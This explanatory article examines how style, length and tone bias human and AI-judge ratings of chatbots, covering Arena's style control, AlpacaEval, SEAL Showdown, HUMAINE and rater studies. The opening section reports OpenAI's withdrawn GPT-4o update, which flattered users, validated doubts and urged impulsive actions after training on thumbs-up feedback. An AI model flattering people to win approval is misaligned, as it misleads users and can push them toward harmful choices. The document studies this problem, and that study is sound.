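In the same month, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. This case involved users' ratings more directly, because OpenAI used them to train the update and to decide whether to release it. The company explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

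The update reached all users by 25 April 2025. It flattered people, but OpenAI was more worried that it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, so it changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

When OpenAI trains a model with reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers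 and probably made the sycophancy worse.

This process could turn a mild preference among users into a strong habit in the model. Even if people press thumbs-up only slightly more often for agreeable answers, training can repeatedly push the model towards agreement unless another signal counteracts it.

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the change. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like the update.

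Some of OpenAI's expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

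The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs-up signal because both measured much the same thing. If users reward agreement, a model trained on their approval will also do well in the test, so a good result is not independent evidence that the model has improved. The expert testers were a more useful check because they also judged whether the model's behaviour fitted OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

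The evidence that ratings caused the problem is limited. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed. User feedback isn't always misleading. It was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it discovered the problem over the weekend. Written complaints can reveal things that click counts don't, and millions of people were using the update by then.

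OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. In its first post, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This change should help with flattery that people tire of, but longer-term ratings may favour flattery too, since the sycophantic assistant also got higher helpfulness ratings in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study.

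## Correcting vote-based rankings for style

Nobody can stop voters on a public website from reacting to length, layout or tone, but analysts can use style control, which estimates how strongly a measured feature is associated with winning and removes that amount from each system's score. *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied this method to the site's rankings. The group wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked higher, and Anthropic's Claude lower, than anecdotal experience suggested they should.

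### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote from the gap between two strengths, a − b. Style control adds a term for how the two answers differ in style:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + g·z))).

Here z is a list of measured differences between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and g is a list of weights, one for each difference. The term g·z multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results. If all the differences are zero, the term is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

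Statisticians use the same method in sport. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a guide to a statistics package, covers it under "home advantage". Football teams win more often at home, so the analyst adds a term for the venue. The estimated team strengths then describe how the teams would do on neutral ground.

A program adjusts the strengths and weights together until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. The analyst then ranks the systems by strength alone. This ranking estimates how the systems would compare if the two answers in every pair matched on the measured features.

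Suppose A wins 56% of its battles against B when their answers are equally long, and 62% when A's answer is one unit longer. The log-odds are 0.24 and 0.49, so the strength gap is 0.24 and the weight for length is the difference, 0.25. If A's answer were one unit longer in every battle, these votes alone could not separate the strength gap from the effect of length. But the weight is the same for all systems, so the program can estimate it from other pairs whose lengths vary more.

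### What one unit of length means

LMSYS measured four features. One was length in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. The others were the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the difference between the answers is

z = normalize((feature of A − feature of B)/(feature of A + feature of B)).

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. A 20-token difference becomes 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

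The "normalize" step puts the features on a common scale so that their weights can be compared. The usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values vary from battle to battle. The post doesn't give the standard deviation for length, so converting one unit into words requires an assumption. For two answers totaling 400 words, one unit would be the difference between 240 and 160 words if the standard deviation were 0.2, between 260 and 140 if it were 0.3, and between 280 and 120 if it were 0.4. One unit therefore probably means that one answer is between one and a half and two and a half times as long as the other.

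In the April 2025 version, the weight for length was 0.2381. If two systems are equally strong and one answer is a unit longer, the longer answer wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2381)), or about 56%. Arena reports strengths on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Multiplying log-odds by 400/ln 10, about 174, converts them to Elo points, so one unit of length is worth about 41 points.

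### The 2024 version

LMSYS fitted the model with length alone, with the three layout features alone, and with all four.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than layout. A feature's weight depends on which other features the model includes. The weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the model included length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

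The correction changed some models' ranks by many places. Models can share a rank in this table because the leaderboard allowed ties at the time.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Layout only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
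| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two models in the table that fell, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, were small, cheap versions of larger ones. The post also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and on harder questions it rose only from fourth to third. Claude 3 Opus rose more on the harder questions, from 14th to seventh.

### Tone and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the style features. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign the chatbot's replies in each conversation to one of five tone categories, from very negative (such as angry or sarcastic) to very positive (such as excited or highly encouraging). They fitted one model with all the features and another with only tone and emoji.

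| Feature | Weight, all features | Weight, tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

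Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose. Length still had by far the largest weight. The weight for emoji was close to zero, so emoji did not seem to win votes by themselves, without the cheerful tone they usually come with.

In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, and Chen and colleagues concluded that voters generally prefer emotional expression to a dry, factual manner. The fitted weights suggest a much milder preference, since the weights for very positive and neutral tone differ by only about 0.05, while a 64% win rate is a log-odds of 0.56. Chen and colleagues don't say how they scaled the tone categories, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, much of the raw advantage probably came from very positive answers also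 being longer or coming from stronger models.

The appeal of a tone also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. Giving each tone a single weight averages its effect across these requests and all others.

### How Arena uses the correction now

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, appears to rank text models with style control by default. The tracking site LLM Reference lists the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made an exception in August 2025 for models that search the web, and went back to ranking them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, so a style weight estimated on one kind of task can't be assumed to apply to another.

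LMArena, as the company called itself for a time, has published the code behind its rankings, including an example for the style-controlled leaderboard. Anyone can run the code on the votes the company releases and change the list of features.

Arena now corrects for more than style. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary conversations into battles partway through. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. In May 2026 Arena added a term to correct for each bias. The preference for the same company might partly be a preference for a familiar manner, but Arena doesn't give a cause in its changelog.

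Arena also stopped using tied ranks and now gives every model its own rank, with a range showing the best and worst ranks that its margin of error allows. If that range covers six places, readers can conclude little from a move of two places after a style correction.

### SEAL Showdown and the appeal of a slow answer

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, runs a similar ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). The votes come from users of the company's chat application. The application occasionally offers them two anonymous answers to their latest message, one from the model they have been using and one from a rival model. They can decline before seeing either answer.

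Longer answers won much more often. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users could also call both answers good or both bad, which probably explains why the two figures don't add up to 100%. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect any difference in quality between models that write briefly and models that write at length.

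Scale AI corrected for differences in token count, number of formatting elements, and loading time. It also included a term for whether a model had already been part of the conversation. The table shows how the style corrections changed the ranks of some of the 13 models.

| Model | No style correction | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
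| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the correction for length. OpenAI's o3 gained from the correction for formatting because it often returned plain text where other models returned formatted text, but its losses from the other two corrections offset that gain.

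Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, a mistake similar to the one that long explanations cause. It also says that unmeasured causes are possible. For example, a model may take longer because it is working through a problem more carefully, which may improve its answer. Correcting for loading time would then penalise the model for useful work. The "thinking" versions of Claude, which reason before they answer, beat the ordinary versions on harder questions, but such questions were too rare to affect the ranking much.

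### The same method for a model judge

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had developed the approach a few months before LMSYS, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, for a test with no human voters. AlpacaEval has a language model judge how often a system's answers to 805 instructions beat a baseline model's answers. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favoured long answers, so Dubois and colleagues estimated what it would prefer if the two answers were the same length.

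They fitted a model with three terms. One is the strength gap and another is the length difference. The last allows for the difficulty of the instruction, since a system may do better against the baseline on essays than on code. The length term is

g·tanh(d/s),

where d is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and then levels off, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. Setting d to zero and averaging over the 805 instructions gives the corrected win rate.

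Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models either to be as concise as possible while giving all necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose | Concise, corrected | Standard, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
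| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

An instruction about length could change GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate by 41 points. The correction cut this to about 10 points and nearly removed the effect for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points when told to be verbose rather than concise. The correction may have been too weak for Claude, or Claude's concise answers may have left out something useful. We can't tell which from the win rates.

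The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for this improvement, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Agreement with Arena can't show that a ranking is free of style effects, because Arena's voters respond to style too. The comparison came before LMSYS introduced style control, so the human ranking still included the voters' preference for length. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and say it probably contains such biases. In the votes that Zhang and colleagues studied, GPT-4 preferred length more strongly than people did, so reducing its preference could bring the two rankings closer without making either neutral. A judge with exactly the same preference for length as the voters might even agree with them better than a judge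 with none.

Style could also still affect rankings that have a correlation of 0.98. Two rankings of 38 models with that correlation typically differ by about two places per model, and style control moved several leading models on Arena by two to five places.

### Does the correction remove real quality?

A longer answer may win because it includes a step, warning or worked example that the shorter one lacks. Style control can't distinguish such an answer from a padded one. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example that writing out the steps for a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and better.

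Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and its answers are typically one unit longer. The raw gap in log-odds is 0.41. Style control subtracts 0.24 for length, which leaves 0.17, or a win rate of about 54%. But if half of the weight for length reflects useful information, the correction should be only 0.12, and A's win rate at equal presentation would be about 57%.

Short, bad answers can also inflate the weight on length. Refusals lost nearly every vote in the Chatbot Arena data that Findeis and colleagues analysed, and refusals are usually short. If the model has no variable for refusals, it will attribute some of their losses to length and score systems that write short answers for other reasons too high. LMSYS mentioned refusal-related words as a feature that analysts could add.

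Defenders of the correction can reply that it removes only the average reward for length. It gives length the same weight for every system, so a model whose long answers are unusually useful will win more often than its length predicts, and those extra wins still raise its estimated strength. People are also poor judges of how much extra length improves an answer. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

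This reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model that adds useful detail at the average rate still loses all the credit for it. LMSYS calls length a confounder, which normally means an outside cause that affects both the system and the vote. Dubois and colleagues more accurately call it a mediator, something through which a system affects the vote. A model's developers choose how much it writes, and that choice partly determines whether its answers win. Whether to count length is therefore a decision about what the ranking should measure, which data can't settle.

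It makes sense to publish both the raw and the corrected rankings. A model gets full credit for length in the raw ranking and none in the corrected one. If extra length is partly useful and partly padding, the model's proper place is somewhere between the two, provided that nothing unmeasured distorts the correction's weights. Randomly giving voters longer or shorter versions of the same answer would provide better evidence, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

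### Traits that nobody has measured

The correction adjusts only for the features on its list. Jokes, flattery, a confident voice or a likeable character can still win votes that count towards a model's estimated strength. The original style control, for example, did not adjust for any votes that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick won with compliments.

Analysts can respond by controlling for more features, as Chen and colleagues did with tone. LMSYS had already pointed out that a language model could extract traits that a simple count would miss. The weight for length was 0.249 in 2024 and 0.2381 with tone included, which is some evidence that tone wasn't the main cause of the length effect, although the two values come from different votes.

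But correcting for more features can remove real differences in quality. Correcting for agreement with the user, for example, would penalise justified agreement along with flattery. The labels for such traits can also be unreliable, as the disagreements between Gemini and Claude showed.

A constant persona is especially hard to correct for. The ranking model estimates a feature's weight mostly from systems that show the feature in some battles and not in others. If one system makes the same kind of joke in every answer and no other system does, the model can't separate the effect of the jokes from the system's strength, so it attributes any votes won by the jokes to strength. Adding a feature for humour wouldn't help unless other systems were funny some of the time.

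### Can developers move to traits outside the correction?

Once a ranking stops rewarding length and lists, a developer who wants a higher rank has reason to look for something else voters like. For example, the 2024 version of style control counted headers, lists and bold text, but not tables.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), lets a developer choose the hidden instructions for its model, test several unreleased variants under anonymous names, and see their results privately. A developer could therefore try the same model with several personas and release the most popular one. Arena marks a score from anonymous tests as preliminary until the released model has gathered enough new votes. This guards against a repeat of the Llama 4 case, but it does not stop a developer from publicly releasing a model whose persona appeals to voters.

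AlpacaEval's rankings suggest that developers respond to such incentives. When Dubois and colleagues corrected for length, the models that lost the most places were openly available ones trained on preference data. This is consistent with developers exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers, but it doesn't prove that they did so deliberately.

Developers can game the correction itself. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%, because it attributed the losses to short length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. They then added a penalty that limits how much of the result can be attributed to length, which lowered the score to 12.2%. The manipulation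 worked because AlpacaEval estimates a separate length weight for each model. Arena's shared weight should be harder to manipulate, since one developer's answers are only a small part of the data.

The strongest reply to this objection is that the correction removes the easiest advantage to gain, which is length. Making a model write more takes little skill, and length had about five times the weight of any other feature in the 2025 version. If the remaining traits win fewer votes, a developer gains less by pursuing them. However, those weights are based on answers from models that mostly varied only a little in tone, so they may not predict what happens when a developer tests dozens of personas to find the one voters like best.

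### What remains in a corrected score

Style control doesn't distinguish between taste, inference and content change. For a measured feature such as length, it removes their average combined effect, including the value of any extra information. The effect of an unmeasured trait stays in the rankings, except for any part that the measured features capture.

In the earlier example about keeping bread in the fridge, the plain answer has 24 words and the master baker's has 40, a proportional difference of 16/64, or 0.25. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and the 2025 weight, the formula predicts that the baker will win about 55% of votes on length alone. This prediction is the same whether the extra words give a useful tip about reheating or falsely claim thirty years of baking experience. If the false claim makes voters trust the baker more, the votes gained beyond 55% still count towards the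 model's strength.

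## Changing the questions, the raters and the outcome measured

Style control adjusts votes that people have already cast. An evaluator can also change the evaluation itself by asking about accuracy separately from tone, choosing raters who are better at spotting mistakes, or measuring what people achieve with an answer.

### Answers with planted flaws

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested which flaws in answers raters would penalise. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 questions that need no special expertise, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had several minor errors and one had several major errors. The other two were factually correct but imitated learners of English, one who made a few language mistakes and one whose grammar was poor. Wu and Aji read every answer and edited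 those that did not follow the instructions.

The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

Pairing the answers in every combination and in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. A crowd of 377 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the better answer in each pair or called a tie. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. All 20 had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which suggests that they knew English well but not that they knew the subjects. The table shows Elo ratings, which average 1000, for some of the answers.

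| Answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd raters scored long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, and about level with correct answers with poor grammar. Wu and Aji conclude that raters treat factual errors more leniently than brevity or bad grammar. The experts were this lenient only with minor errors. They rated an answer with one minor error above a short correct one, but rated answers with major errors far below both the short and the ungrammatical ones.

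A short answer also contains less advice, so preferring a longer one isn't necessarily a mistake. Comparing answers of the same length is more revealing. Based on the ratings, and counting a tie as half a win, the crowd would favour a correct 100-word answer over a 100-word answer with several major errors only about 59% of the time, compared with about 83% for the experts. The experts' ratings are imprecise because each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

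### Separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language

Wu and Aji argue that a single score hides how much weight a rater gives to each quality. They therefore asked raters to choose which answer in each pair was more accurate, which was more helpful and which had better language. They also asked GPT-4 these questions one at a time, using it as an automatic judge. The table compares the overall ratings with the ratings for accuracy alone.

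| Answer | Crowd, overall | Crowd, accuracy | Experts, overall | Experts, accuracy | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1056 | 1162 | 1180 | 1482 | 1200 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1026 | 1137 | 1090 | 1415 | 1120 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1036 | 1024 | 1044 | 1206 | 993 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1015 | 1108 | 1076 | 771 | 1018 |
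| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 963 | 1029 | 1040 | 1096 | 1158 |

Separate scores improved GPT-4's judgments. It placed short correct answers below long ones with several minor errors when it gave one overall verdict, but judging accuracy alone, it placed the short correct answers above every answer with a factual error. Its penalty for poor grammar also shrank, from 711 points to 182 for long answers.

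Separate questions did not help the crowd workers. When asked only which answer was more accurate, they still rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, by 73 points compared with 62 in their overall ratings. The experts' accuracy ratings were much like their overall ratings, so the separate question added little for them. Wu and Aji take this similarity as a sign that the experts were already giving priority to accuracy.

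This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix human ratings by redesigning the form. A question about errors lets raters record the ones they notice but doesn't help them find the ones they missed.

### How a general impression survives separate questions

Asking raters about each quality separately can also fail, because their overall impression affects every rating they give. In Hosking and colleagues' test with mismatched answers, workers marked irrelevant answers as less factual too.

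Wu and Aji's results show signs of a halo effect. Among crowd raters, answers with poor grammar rated 45 points lower for language than fully correct answers of the same length. They also rated 41 points lower for accuracy, although their facts were right. Among experts, the gaps were 117 and 104 points. Poor grammar may have made some statements harder to understand, so a halo effect may not account for the whole gap in accuracy.

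Raters can also misread the criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators rated language models' answers over three rounds. They confused groundedness, which is whether an answer has support, with depth, and usefulness with relevance or general credibility. They reduced many criteria to a few intuitive judgements and relied on features such as length and the number of references. In the third round, which took a more analytical approach, they still disagreed about what the criteria meant.

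Evaluators can't easily tell from a completed form how much halo remains, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined trained human raters who had scored school essays on several traits. It calculated the correlation left between the trait scores after a statistical model had accounted for the essays' overall quality. For the same raters, this correlation was between 0 and 0.26 when the model used only human scores, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also used scores from language models. A lower correlation than in another study therefore doesn't show that a new form has reduced the halo.

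One remedy is to ask each person a single question. *Style Over Substance* has some evidence for this, but only from GPT-4. When one prompt asked for all three judgements, GPT-4 rated answers with one minor error as more accurate than short correct ones (1221 against 1146). When each judgement had its own prompt, the order reversed (1120 against 1158). The human raters saw all three questions on the same page, so the study can't show whether separating the questions would have helped them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which also tests automatic judges, uses one criterion at a time in its main runs to avoid halo effects.

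Splitting the form stops one recorded judgement from influencing the next, but the person who judges accuracy still sees the answer's layout and tone, so style can influence each judgement.

### One overall question beside several specific ones

Two later projects asked the same people for both an overall choice and several specific ones. *REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025) used 1,003 requests in Russian, each with answers from two of six openly available models. Three native speakers compared every pair on ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and unnatural language, and then chose the better answer overall.

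The leading model depended on the question. With Bradley–Terry scores, Llama 2 7B came first overall, for factual accuracy, and for following the request, but ruGPT-3.5 was the most fluent and a version of Mistral 7B contradicted itself least. Scoring the same judgements with Elo changed the leaders overall and for fluency.

Annotators did not always agree more when the question was specific. At least two of the three chose the same label for 89.3% of pairs on factual accuracy and 89.0% on the overall choice. With four possible labels, three people choosing at random would reach a majority 62.5% of the time, so there was considerable disagreement on both. The annotators always reached a majority on refusals and harmfulness, which are easier to see.

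Everyone in Pugachev and colleagues' study answered all the questions, so the study can show that different criteria produce different rankings, but not that specific questions make people less sensitive to style. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to a form with an overall question or one with specific questions, and showing both groups the same content in different styles. A literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that did this. Wu and Aji's comparison is the closest, and it gives little reason to expect a large improvement among ordinary raters.

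### HUMAINE

The other, much larger project is HUMAINE, a human leaderboard run by Prolific, the company that recruits participants for many of these studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how it works. All three authors work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in recruited raters.

Anyone can vote on Arena, but HUMAINE recruits people from 22 groups in the United States and Britain, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chooses a topic and talks to two anonymous models at once. Both models receive the same messages, and the participant has to send at least three. The participant then picks the better model, or calls a tie, on five questions:

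- **Core task performance and reasoning:** how well the model did the task and reasoned about it.
- **Communication style and presentation:** its language, tone and personality, and whether the amount of detail was right.
- **Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness:** how smoothly it handled the conversation.
- **Trust, ethics and safety:** how reliable, transparent and safe it seemed.
- **Overall winner:** the participant's preference with everything taken into account.

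The paper covers 23,404 participants and 28 models. Its statistical model extends Bradley–Terry to handle ties, estimates how each demographic group differs from the average, and weights the groups by their share of the population in census data.

The rankings differ by criterion. xAI's Grok 3 came second for task performance but eighth for both communication style and fluidity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second for fluidity, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Petrova and colleagues say in one place that it led on every criterion, but in another that a DeepSeek model led on communication style. Ranks on the live leaderboard may now differ, since Prolific adds new models to it.

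A model that leads on nearly every question may be good at everything, or it may benefit from a halo effect. HUMAINE can't distinguish the two, because each participant answers all five questions after the same conversation. It also has no question about verified accuracy. Most conversations were requests for information, and health was the most common subject, so many participants probably could not tell whether the models were right.

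Participants called a tie on trust in 65% of comparisons but an overall tie in only 10%. The high rate of ties on trust suggests that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to trust one model more than the other. Among people aged 18 to 34, 32% of comparisons were ties on task performance and 9.7% were ties overall, so in at least 22% of comparisons they named an overall winner while judging the two models equal at the task. For people aged 55 and over, the figure was at least 26%.

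Something other than perceived task performance must have decided those choices. Communication style is a plausible candidate, since participants called a tie on that question in only 17 to 20% of comparisons. But some participants may have been responding to fluidity, or may have picked one just to avoid calling a tie. An overall vote alone would not have shown any of this, so the other questions are worth asking even if a halo effect influences the answers.

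Recruiting a balanced sample changes whose preferences count. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Neighbouring models in the lower part of the ranking were often statistically indistinguishable, so some of these differences in rank may mean little. A representative sample gives a fairer average of people's reactions to style, but its members can still mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

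### Changing the raters

Wu and Aji's study is the best available evidence on **expertise**. The gap between correct answers and answers with major errors was 66 points for the crowd and 270 for the experts. But the two groups were not randomly assigned. The experts also cost more and took about two minutes per comparison, while the crowd only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Greater care, as well as better education, could therefore explain the experts' advantage. Experts still favoured longer answers. Those in Wu and Aji's study preferred correct long answers to correct short ones about as strongly as the crowd did, and MultiPref's experts favoured longer answers nearly as much as its non-experts.

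Experts may be less impressed by warmth than crowd workers are. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts on four sets of conversations. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 components of empathy and agreed poorly with the experts. The comparison covered empathic communication in general, so the gap may be a different size for chat assistants.

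The literature search found no study that varied raters' training, time, payment or fact-checking aids and measured how much style then affected their ratings of chat assistants. Some evaluations use one or more of these, but without a comparison group.

Careful studies often **train** their raters. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) required workers to pass a quiz on the meaning of each criterion and to rate every turn of a dialogue before rating the whole. It also included hidden test items with expert-checked answers, and excluded workers who agreed with the experts less than 30% of the time. A quiz can stop people from reading "groundedness" as "depth", but it doesn't give them the facts they would need to judge an unfamiliar answer.

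More time might allow raters to check a claim or reconsider a first impression. Wu and Aji imposed a 20-second delay on every crowd worker, so their study shows only that workers still overlooked serious errors after a short compulsory wait.

**Paying raters for accuracy** would give them a reason to look harder. The evaluator must already know which answers are correct, so this suits questions about facts but not questions about enjoyment. Paying raters to agree with one another would avoid that requirement, but it could reward them for sharing a bias. For example, if most raters trust a confident tone, a rater who wants the bonus should trust it too.

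**Sources and fact-checking aids** most directly address Hosking and colleagues' finding that workers missed most factual errors. A rater who can look up how starch behaves in the fridge doesn't need to guess from an answer's tone whether it is correct. If the aid is itself a fluent language model, it could introduce a new bias, because raters might also trust its explanations based on their tone.

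### Outcomes beside ratings

An evaluator can also measure something that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the answer, such as whether a coding assistant's program passes its tests. A specialist can check factual claims. For advice, the evaluator can ask people later what happened, such as whether the bread went stale. The follow-up has to ask about events rather than request ratings, because ratings collected over several weeks can also favour flattery, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

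Ratings do not always match outcomes. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, measured both in a study of 162 people. Each participant worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Before starting, they saw a page that either described their model accurately or presented it as a more capable or a less capable one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might be told it was GPT-5.

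Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message about a job application and invent funny phrases for sets of initials. They rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale and its intelligence on a seven-point scale, before and after the tasks. GPT-5 scored the finished work against written criteria.

Before the tasks, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average, compared with 4.79 for people with an undersold one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the work depended significantly on which model people had used, but not on how it had been described to them.

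Morabito and colleagues also asked what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The quality of the person's work did not correlate significantly with the change on the usefulness and ease-of-use scale (r = −0.01) or the change in perceived intelligence (r = 0.11). Both changes correlated more strongly with whether the model had met the person's expectations (r = 0.47 and 0.50) and with growth in their confidence about working with it (r = 0.47 and 0.36).

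The weak link with quality has other possible explanations. GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, which was also the level of agreement among the human raters. Such noisy scores would hide a modest relationship. Asking whether a model met expectations is also much like asking whether one's opinion of it has improved, so a strong correlation between the two is unsurprising.

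The experiment varied a model's reputation, not its style. A persona that boasts of its abilities might raise expectations in a similar way, but the study did not test this. Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, which goes further than their evidence. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so reputation can affect a vote only if the voter guesses which model is answering.

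The closest parallel for style itself is Derner and colleagues' experiment, in which people's satisfaction with NAVI did not depend significantly on whether they had found the embassy. Users of the friendly version were both more satisfied and more likely to find the embassy, so ratings and outcomes can agree. Measuring outcomes can show whether a popular style comes with better results, worse results or neither.

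Outcomes depend on the user's skill as well as the assistant's, and many requests, such as one for consolation, have no result that anyone can check. Outcomes also don't show whether people enjoyed the conversation, which an evaluator may legitimately want to know. Evaluators can record both the outcome and the user's enjoyment.

### The designs compared

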